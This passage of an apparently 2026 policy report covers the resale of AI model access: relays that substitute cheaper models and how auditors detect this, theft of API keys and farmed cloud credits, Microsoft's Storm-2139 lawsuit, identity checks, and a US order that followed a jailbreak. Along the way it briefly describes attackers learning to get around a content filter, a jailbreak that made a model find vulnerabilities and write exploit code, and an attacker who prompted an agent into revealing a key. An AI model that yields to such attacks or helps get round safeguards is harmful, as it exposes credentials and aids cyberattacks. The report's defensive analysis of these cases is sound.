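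| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Only four of the 11 mismatches look like the classic fraud, in which a seller replaces a model with a small, free one from another company. Another four point to a newer or larger model from the same company, which a seller would be unlikely to choose to save money. The other three point to an older or non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

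Even the GPT-5 mismatches are doubtful. GLM-4-9B is a small Chinese model that should do far worse than GPT-5 at competition mathematics, but the endpoints that resembled it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. Fingerprinting always returns the closest match among its 60 reference models, even if the real model is not one of them. These endpoints may have served a stronger model outside that set, or GPT-5 itself with altered instructions.

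### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A second method avoids naming a model and only tests whether a relay's answers could have come from the official one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many answers to the same question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a statistic that can be written as:

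T = S(official, official) + S(relay, relay) − 2 × S(official, relay)

S is the average similarity between pairs of answers. In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same word fragment or character. If both sets come from the same model, T is close to zero, because a relay answer resembles an official answer as much as two official answers resemble each other. T is larger if the models differ.

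Suppose an auditor asks each service ten times to pick blue or green. The official model picks blue seven times and the relay picks it three times. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Ten official answers form 45 pairs, of which 24 match, so S(official, official) is 24/45, or about 0.53. S(relay, relay) is the same. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each service, 42 match, so S(official, relay) is 0.42. T is 24/45 + 24/45 − 2 × 0.42, or about 0.23.

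The auditor tests whether chance could explain this by repeatedly shuffling the 20 answers, splitting them into two groups of ten and recalculating T. The table shows the result for ten answers per service and for 50 in the same proportions.

| Answers per service | Official (blue, green) | Relay (blue, green) | T | Random groupings with T at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 0.23 | 18% |
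| 50 | 35, 15 | 15, 35 | 0.30 | Under 0.1% |

Ten answers are too few to accuse anyone, but 50 are more than enough. *AgentProv* (2026) notes that with a fixed list of options, the measure reduces to the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies. Here blue and green each differ by 0.4, so the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. T is slightly lower because it subtracts the difference expected by chance.

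Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit a relay by asking five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and comparing the answer counts using a standard chi-squared test. An audit cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

Zhang and colleagues applied the equality test to their resellers' answers on four of the benchmarks and found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, including those for all eight of A's models on the science questions.

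### Other causes of a mismatch

A mismatch between a relay's answers and the official ones doesn't prove that the relay substituted another model. Gao and colleagues tested 31 versions of Meta's Llama models sold openly by nine companies in 2024, and 11 differed from the model Meta had published. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. Further training also changes the answers slightly, as does a watermark, a deliberate bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable later. A provider can also update a model after the auditor has collected the reference answers.

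Settings and hidden instructions also affect results. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a pilot for a later audit, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusals from their requests. They also found signs that some relays add their own instructions. The official API counted one question to GPT-6 Astra as 36 tokens, while three relays reported more than 4,400. A hidden system prompt, which places standing instructions before the customer's text, would explain the difference, but so would false accounting. The researchers could check the balance at only one of the three relays, and it charged customers for the extra tokens.

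Researchers disagree about how often these effects cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones that they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and the equality test 4.67%, though the equality test missed 18.67% of substitutions. But in *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave honest endpoints varied instructions and settings. Fingerprinting then raised 19 false alarms in 30 trials, and the equality test raised 29. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which raised none, so they had a reason to choose conditions in which the older methods would do badly.

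The difference affects how to interpret the audit's main result, that 11 of 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, about one of 24 honest endpoints would fail, so 11 failures would be strong evidence of substitution. At a rate of 19 in 30, about 15 honest endpoints would fail. The true rate depends on how much the relays altered requests, which nobody outside them knows. The 45.83% is best read as the share of endpoints that did not behave like the model on sale, and the share that served a different model may be considerably smaller.

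Newer tests are designed to allow for honest variation. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrates its test on a range of legitimate settings. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and could still detect a seller who replaced 10% of answers. Sellers may also recognise a test and send only those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries designed to avoid recognisable patterns, but its method needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it cannot be used to check Claude or GPT.

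### Claude relays and the meaning of price

Later audits cover Claude. Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six relay platforms with obscure factual questions that each model answers the same way every time, sometimes incorrectly. Seven endpoints failed, including six of the 11 that sold Claude. All six GPT-5.4 endpoints passed. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and found that nine gave significantly different answers from the official API for at least one model. They included only relays that had an English website and accepted cards or PayPal, so their sample probably resembles the Chinese retail trade only loosely.

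A low price is probably a warning sign, but a high price doesn't guarantee quality. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten relays that undercut the official price and two of ten that didn't, a gap that chance would produce about 7% of the time. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers on the same seven platforms, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five of the cheap tiers and one of the expensive ones. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's price and its accuracy, and concluded that price doesn't indicate quality. But most of their endpoints cost between 70% and 110% of the official price, so they could learn little about the much deeper discounts in the Claude trade.

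A single test doesn't reliably show what a reseller will deliver later. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests after 11 to 18 days, seven of 35 results changed. They also found partial substitution hard to detect. In their simulations, a relay that answered a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna escaped detection 96% of the time.

### Consequences for counting leakage and for safety research

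When a customer pays for Claude and receives a Chinese model, no access to Claude has leaked. Counts of relay customers, such as the 4,000 network addresses that Team Cymru saw connecting to one cluster, therefore overstate how many people reach the real model.

The size of the overstatement is uncertain, and the 45.83% exaggerates it. Of the 18 endpoints that Zhang and colleagues bought as OpenAI or Google models, 15 most closely resembled a model from the advertised company, though sometimes not the model advertised. A customer who orders GPT-5-mini and gets GPT-5 has still obtained restricted American technology. The overstatement could be larger for Claude, where six of 11 tests failed, but a failed test doesn't identify what the relay served instead.

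Substitution also affects AI safety research. A team that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through one of the three resellers would have reported that the model resists the letter-scrambling jailbreak much better than it does. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the 187 papers, so nobody knows how many contain such errors. They advise researchers who can't use an official API to publish the address they used, test it before starting, and repeat a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests.

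### Tracing accounts through test purchases

Outside auditors can examine a relay's answers but can't see whose account it used to get them. A provider could find out by buying a little credit from the relay, sending a harmless request containing a random phrase nobody else would write, and searching its own traffic for that phrase. If the relay forwarded the request to the provider, the phrase would appear under the account the relay used. The provider could then look for other accounts with the same payment card, phone number or network address.

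One purchase may expose only a small part of a relay's account pool. If a relay spread requests at random over 200 accounts, 200 test requests would reveal about 126 of them, and finding 95% of them would take about 600 requests. A relay that keeps each customer on one account would reveal only that account, so the investigator would need to pose as several customers. The operator could also add new accounts during the test.

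Some requests would not appear in the developer's logs, because the relay may have answered with another model or sent the request through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, whose logs the developer can't search. A missing phrase is therefore weak evidence of substitution. If an account has zero data retention, the provider would have to check for the phrase as the request arrives.

Finding an account also doesn't identify the person running the relay. The provider may be able to trace the account only to an account merchant, or to a company whose stolen key or public chatbot the relay is exploiting. If it belongs to such a company, the provider would need to have the company replace the key or restrict the chatbot, rather than close the company's account.

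## Stolen keys and farmed cloud credits

Some resellers sell access that they stole from a provider's paying customers or obtained with free credit from a cloud company. Security researchers call the theft LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that the thieves use. Sysdig, a cloud security company that reported the practice in 2024, found that some thieves wanted to use the models themselves for free. Others sold access to people a provider had banned or to buyers in countries under sanctions.

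### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules forbid. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

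According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group's service had two parts. A program called de3u gave users a simple page for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image model, without writing code. A relay then forwarded the requests to Azure with the stolen keys. De3u also showed users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, and Microsoft says this helped the group learn how to get around the filter.

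Some members wrote the tools and others sold access to them, often at several levels of service and price. Many of the customers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. But three of the users Microsoft sued do not seem to have made anything its rules forbid, so stolen access also attracted people with ordinary uses for it.

Microsoft admits in the complaint that it does not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys, but in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published the same day, it says that members collected exposed credentials from public sources. Programmers often leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run programs that search for them.

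The lawsuit helped Microsoft identify the group. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the service, and the case became public in January 2025. Members then speculated online about who the defendants were, and one wrote that a defendant had revealed a real name on two programming sites. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Other suspected members published the lawyers' personal details and photographs.

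Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence that legal action deters such groups. But the theft described in the complaint ended when Microsoft replaced the stolen keys in September 2024, three months before it sued. The lawsuit took away the group's website and exposed some of its members, which may have made it harder for them to start again with other keys.

Because the keys were stolen, Microsoft could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It also claimed $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations of copyright law, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million in all. Collecting that money from people in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult.

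Microsoft dropped its claims against one suspect in Illinois to avoid interfering with a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer members to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere. Law360's docket page for the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), records the seizure order but no final judgment.

### Free credit as a source of cheap access

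Cloud companies give new customers free credit, hoping they will become paying customers. In August 2026 Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, described two English-language services that claimed to turn this credit into cheap access to Claude.

The operators of the first, Poison Claude, said on their website that they pooled AWS accounts with free credit and charged 5–15% of the official price. AWS was offering new customers $100 of credit that they could spend on models in Bedrock, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Buyers paid Poison Claude in cryptocurrency and received a key that worked with Claude Code.

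At those prices, $100 of credit brings in only $5 to $15, so the operators have to obtain each account for less than that. They also need a constant supply of new accounts. If 872 customers each used $200 worth of Claude a month, the operators would need 1,744 new $100 accounts every month.

The figure of 872 comes from a status page that the operators left open to the public, which listed 872 of 881 users as active. The page did not define "active", but a share of 99% suggests that it counted every open account, including those of people who had stopped using the service. Fewer than 872 people were therefore probably using Poison Claude. Okta thinks that the Chinese-language services are more numerous and much larger.

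Okta writes that Poison Claude passed its customers' requests to Anthropic. But if the operators were spending Bedrock credit, the requests went to AWS instead, and Anthropic could not have found the accounts in its own logs. The operators could also have lied about the source of their access, since buyers may be more comfortable with unused credit than with stolen keys.

The second service, Ecomagent, said it used credit for startups. Anthropic offers startups $25,000 to $100,000, and Google offers AI startups up to $350,000, as much as 3,500 AWS accounts with $100 of welcome credit each. Startups have to apply for these grants, so a reseller would need a convincing fake company or a real one willing to sell its credit.

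Ecomagent's website showed a sample answer with an identifier that began "msg_vrtx", a form that points to Google's Vertex AI. When Okta tested the service, however, none of the answers had such an identifier. The sample suggests that Ecomagent had used Google's platform at some point, but it doesn't show where the access came from at the time of the test. Ecomagent also exposed its user count, which The Hacker News puts at nearly 970.

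Okta reported its findings to Anthropic, AWS, Google and Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and hides the addresses of the websites' servers. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of Poison Claude's main site, but as of 16 July it had declined to act on the separate domain that customers' programs connected to. Existing customers could therefore keep using the service without seeing the warning, though it may have discouraged new buyers.

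Okta also studied sign-ups at an AI video company that offered free trials. It counted more than 105,000 automated attempts from 251 network addresses, an average of over 400 each. Okta's technical report dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) says they took place over one month in 2026. The June 2023 date is probably a misprint. Over one month, the total would average about 3,500 attempts a day.

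### The trade in stolen access in late 2026

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that LLMjacking had increased significantly that year. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, reports that Google's researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise free replacement login details if the provider closes the first account.

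Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, published more detail in November. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that some criminals break into companies and others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool and resell the stolen access. One, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of models that cost $100 to $250 by subscription.

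Google's researchers believe that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. Its price is weak evidence for that, because relays offer similar discounts by splitting subscriptions. Stronger evidence is that the researchers linked Jet Night to a supplier who used one victim's access to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Okta also mentions a bill of nearly $1 million without naming the victim, so the two reports may describe the same theft.

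In a May 2026 case, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before a rate limit slowed the traffic. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that the security company CrowdStrike thought many of the requests came from a reseller's customers. The requests varied in length and went to several models and regions, which would be unusual for one person's project.

Many stolen keys and login tokens come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved credentials from a victim's computer. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data from 5,871 infected machines, which a criminal vendor had released on Telegram in August 2026 as a free sample. The data included 24 API keys that still worked, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. It also included 561 Anthropic session tokens, which keep a browser logged in. Someone who copies a valid token can often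 enter the account without a password or a second login step.

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, which is true only if Google's tokens count as AI-related. Google's tokens were on 4,144 machines, but they log a person in to all of Google's services, including email. Anthropic's tokens were on 404 machines, or 7%.

Criminals also use stolen access to attack other organisations. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It explained that attackers combine freely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

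The warning gives official support to the concern that leakage helps dangerous users, but the NCSC did not estimate how many attackers bought resold access and how many used open models. The NCSC also said the tools exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability. Kirk adds that stolen access makes attacks harder to trace.

### Who pays and who notices first

The account holder usually receives the bill for stolen usage. In February 2026 a thief used a small Mexican company's key to run up $82,314 of Gemini usage in about two days. The company normally spent about $180 a month. By early March, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), the company had asked Google to reduce the bill, but Google had not done so. In April, a software architect whom Kirk describes got an unexpected bill for $25,000.

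The provider bears more of the cost when the thief uses free credit. In March 2026, thieves took about $600,000 of credit from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) explains that a model developer had given it the credit, so METR owed nothing and the developer supplied the computing for free. With farmed credit, the cloud company has no innocent customer to bill.

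METR took about three weeks to stop the theft, even though its staff understand these models well. Its tests often consume huge numbers of tokens, and staff were used to seeing error messages about rate limits. Some staff couldn't see on the dashboard which requests had hit a limit. The credit was free, so there was no bill for anyone to notice. Many companies have a milder form of the same problem. Hultquist argues that thieves can hide easily now because businesses are only starting to learn how much AI they will use.

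A provider may be the first to notice the theft if the thief's customers break its content rules, as they did in Microsoft's case. Ordinary programming requests attract less attention. According to Okta, some providers now detect stolen accounts, log the user out and remove the payment card to limit the damage.

Unlike a reseller, a customer whose key was stolen has every reason to help the provider. The provider can ask whether a sudden increase in usage is genuine and expect an honest answer, and the customer can compare the requests with its own records.

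### Protecting keys and login tokens

Automated scanners can search a company's code for keys before the company publishes it, or soon afterwards. Scans of published code have to be quick because thieves search it too. Help Net Security describes a group that collected keys from GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

A METR researcher had put a key on a personal server that ran AI agents behind a login page. A software fault silently turned off the login check, and an attacker asked an agent to reveal the key. Scanning published code would not have prevented this theft. METR's most sensitive keys give access to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards. Because METR kept those keys separate and the researcher had no access to them, the theft exposed only models that anyone could pay to use.

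Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A program uses a protected secret to request a temporary token, sends that token with its requests, and asks for another when it expires. Expiry can help substantially. In the infostealer sample, only 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens (29%) were still valid when the vendor released the data, though buyers who pay for fresher data would probably get a larger share of valid tokens. Expiry gives little protection if the thief takes the secret or stays on the victim's server, as METR's attacker did, because the thief can then obtain new tokens.

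Microsoft recommends temporary tokens from its Entra login service for important programs on Azure. But in the complaint, Microsoft describes permanent keys as the default for most Azure services, so customers who never change the settings get permanent keys instead.

Tying a key to registered network addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, does not stop a thief who sends requests from inside the victim's network. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who set up relays after gaining access to a victim's systems, and traffic from those systems could look like the company's own.

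Device-Bound Session Credentials can protect browser logins in a similar way. The browser proves that it holds a secret stored on one device, so a copied session token fails elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, supports the method, but each website also has to add support. The method doesn't protect API keys, and malware could still act through the browser on the infected computer.

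### Spending caps and alerts

A spending cap saves more money the faster the provider enforces it. The Mexican company normally spent about $6 a day. During the theft, its bill grew by about $41,000 a day, or $1,700 an hour. The table applies that rate to three arrangements, for a two-day theft and for a three-week theft like METR's.

| Arrangement | Bill after 2 days | Bill after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
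| No cap | $82,000 | $864,000 |
| Cap of $20 a day, enforced at once | $40 | $420 |
| Cap of $20 a day, with spending figures an hour out of date | $3,500 | $36,000 |

The cap allows more than three times the company's normal daily usage and still prevents over 99.9% of the loss. The thief passes the limit in less than a minute, so if the figures are an hour late, the spending continues until they update. At the rate of the Jet Night theft, an hour's delay would cost about $125,000.

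Caps can hurt legitimate users, because once a thief has spent the day's $20, the company's own programs stop too. This could be serious for a business that depends on them. Large customers with irregular needs have to set high limits. If METR had allowed itself $5,000 a day, a thief could have taken $105,000 in three weeks. At the time, METR had no way to put a limit on that kind of key.

A cap has to cover the whole cloud account rather than one key, because an intruder who controls the account may create more keys or turn on other AI services. Google's researchers saw a group they call UNC6993 try to do both, and the charges it ran up quickly passed $100,000. Sysdig had already seen attackers turn on models the victim had never used. Changing the cap should require a login that a stolen key doesn't provide.

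Alerts let the customer keep working while someone investigates, but they depend on a person reading them in time. If the Jet Night theft had begun at midnight, an email read at eight in the morning would have been too late to save any of the money. Google recommends both alerts and caps, and wants security staff as well as accountants to see billing data, according to ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*.

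Resellers can also keep each account's usage below the level that sets off an alert. Techzine's *LLM hijackers target DeepSeek API* reports that some relays used as many as 55 stolen DeepSeek keys to spread the load. Thieves who do this get less usage from each key but keep it longer. A provider can see all 55 accounts and look for similar changes across them, which no single victim can do.

### Stricter sign-up for free credit

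Controls that protect a customer's key don't stop credit farming, because the reseller controls the account from the start. A spending cap doesn't help either, since the reseller plans to spend exactly the credit that comes with the account. The cloud company has to make accounts harder to obtain or their credit less useful for resale.

Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys at sign-up. A passkey is a cryptographic login secret that a phone, computer or password manager stores in place of a password. Okta says it has seen no passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks, and argues that requiring them would make large-scale registration too expensive. Okta sells software that supports passkeys, so it benefits if companies follow this advice. Passkeys may be absent from current fraud only because few free trials require them. A passkey shows that someone controls a login secret, but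 not that each account belongs to a different person.

Limits on sign-ups would be simpler. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to slow down registrations that use disposable email addresses. A limit on registrations per network address would have affected the 251 addresses that Okta saw, though operators could rent more.

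Cloud companies could also release credit in stages, or prevent it from being spent on the most expensive models. At Poison Claude's prices, an account that started with $20 of credit would earn its operator only $1 to $3, which might not cover the cost of registering it. Genuine new customers would have less credit to experiment with at first, but could receive the rest after a few weeks of normal use.

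## Ownership rules, identity checks and the US order of June 2026

Limits on sign-ups make accounts more expensive to collect, but they don't determine who may hold one. Anthropic has tried to control that with ownership rules since September 2025 and with checks of identity documents since April 2026. In June 2026 the US government issued an order restricting access by nationality, and Anthropic complied by switching off its two strongest models for every customer.

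### Tracing ownership through layers

Anthropic's regional ban originally depended on a customer's location, so a Chinese group could buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. The ownership rule closed that gap. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence agencies wherever they operate, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude for distillation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenAI had blocked access from China a year earlier, but the ownership test was new. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) nevertheless describes the rule as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

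The rule bans organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, from there. Anthropic's announcement gives no method for measuring indirect ownership, and the choice of method can determine whether an organisation is banned.

Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60% of each of two holding companies, one in the Cayman Islands and one in Singapore. The Cayman company owns 40% of a software firm, the Singapore company owns 30%, and the firm's founders own the rest. One way to calculate the parent's stake in the firm is to multiply the shares along each chain and add the results. This gives 24% plus 18%, or 42%, so the firm may use Claude. The other way is to count a holding company's whole stake if the parent owns a majority of that company. This gives 40% plus 30%, or 70%, so Anthropic would ban the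 firm.

The US Treasury uses the second method for sanctions, with a threshold of 50% or more. This method suits a rule about control better, because the parent can outvote the other owners of each holding company, and the two holding companies together can outvote the founders. But it is easy to get around, as the table shows.

| Parent's share of the Cayman and Singapore companies | Ownership by multiplying shares | Ownership by counting majorities |
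|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 42% | 70% |
| 49% and 60% | 38% | 30% |
| 49% and 49% | 34% | 0% |

The parent reduces its measured ownership from 70% to zero by selling 11% of each holding company. It may keep control through board seats or a friendly minority shareholder. Anthropic's broader wording about control would still cover the firm, but proving control takes more than a list of shareholders.

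A shell company avoids the ownership calculation by having an employee, a relative or a paid local director hold the shares in their own name, so that the company register shows no Chinese owner. When Anthropic verifies a business, it asks for the legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic can use the number to look up public filings, but those often don't show who the registered shareholders are acting for.

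A federal rule on rented computing power, issued in November 2026, is stricter. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before going ahead. Anthropic could similarly require business customers to name their ultimate owners. Some would lie, but a false written declaration would make a fraud case easier to bring.

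There is little public evidence of the rule's effect. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, seven months after the rule began. Some of that use may come from Chinese-owned firms, but some may also come from people in China who connect through Singapore, or from the city's many well-paid programmers. The rule hardly affects relays that use accounts in individuals' names.

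### What a photo ID and a selfie establish

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to its help page, it may ask when users want certain capabilities, as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety or legal reasons. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic has not said which capabilities. This vagueness makes the check harder for account merchants to avoid, but honest customers can't predict it either. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026).

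An outside company, Persona, carries out the check. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may then have to take a selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs. Anyone verifying an organisation also has to show an ID.

A passed check shows that someone matching an apparently genuine document was present at that moment, but not where that person lives, who pays for the account or who will use it next. The verified person can hand over the password or API key a minute later, and a recruit paid by an account merchant may never use Claude. Anthropic could require another selfie at random intervals, which would force the merchant to stay in touch with every recruit but would also interrupt honest users at work.

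Anthropic runs identity checks on only some accounts, so many people never face one. Qian was still reaching Claude from mainland China through a server in Singapore without triggering a check. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Chinese social media immediately filled with posts from people who had tried it. The posts show that the checks still had gaps two months after they began, but not how many people the checks kept out.

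In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some API customers to verify their organisation before using its most advanced models. One person had to present an ID from a country OpenAI supports, and at launch each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Someone recruited to pass the check could therefore verify about four organisations a year. This hinders bulk registration but is much less of an obstacle to a relay that needs only one organisation with a high spending limit.

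OpenAI also vets customers for its cybersecurity models. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, individuals verified their identity and companies could apply for a whole team. An approved company decides who is on its team, so OpenAI depends on the company's own controls. GPT-6 Cyber's requirement to register network addresses deals with the problem of customers passing on their access more directly than a selfie does, because anyone who shares a key must also carry the other person's traffic through the registered network.

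### The cost to legitimate users

Persona, not Anthropic, stores the IDs and selfies. Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal, and promises not to train models on them. Gadget Review reports that Persona also creates templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data. If this data leaked, users could not change their faces the way they can change a password.

Some legitimate users can't pass the identity check. They may have no physical photo ID or no phone with a camera, and Anthropic rejects temporary paper documents and digital driving licences. Blurry photographs, expired documents and technical faults cause other failures. Users get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic for help.

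The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues more broadly against legal requirements to identify AI customers. In its example, a security tester at a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang both ask a model to map a network. The requests look identical, so the provider would have to ask about each customer's work, and the criminal would lie. Truthful answers from honest companies would build up into a record of which systems have weaknesses, and anyone who broke into that database could use it to choose targets. Researchers who feared government review might also move to open models, where no provider can watch for misuse.

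Cato supports its case with figures from American banks, which have to report cash transactions above $10,000. In one year, it writes, banks spent $59 billion on compliance and filed 28 million reports, from which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened 275 investigations. That is about one investigation per 100,000 reports. The ratio understates how well the system works, since it includes only IRS investigations and leaves out criminals who avoided banks because of the checks. Anthropic's identity check is also much narrower than bank reporting, because Anthropic doesn't send the government a report on each customer. Cato does accept identity checks for a small group of partners with early access to the most capable models.

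### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

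The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Normally the department publishes rules about which goods need one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

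The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule doesn't count US citizens or permanent residents as foreign, but the order did bar Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

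Even universal identity checks would not have solved the problem. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States. The checks would also have covered only the person who opened each account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a foreign employee could reach the models through a sales platform or coding tool that calls Anthropic's API.

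The shutdown was the only one of the three measures that completely stopped leakage of access to the two models, because a relay can't forward requests to a model that nobody can use. It also ended all legitimate use.

### Named partners and the end of the order

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the listed organisations were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

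The list of organisations replaced the nationality test with one that Anthropic could apply. Anthropic knew which organisations were on the list and could turn on their accounts, while each organisation controlled its own staff. The list therefore restricts access only as well as those internal controls do. Outsiders reached an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a contractor, for example.

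The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but stopped harmless programming requests more often than before. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

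None of those published terms required Anthropic to identify foreign users. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent foreign nationals' access. The order defined the intended user by nationality, but the government accepted a fix that changed what the model would do for everyone. That suggests the government's main concern was the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and that export law was the quickest way to act on it.

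The two sides disagreed about how serious the risk was. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

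Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases. The company's later tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the test. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

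### Whether using a hosted model is an export

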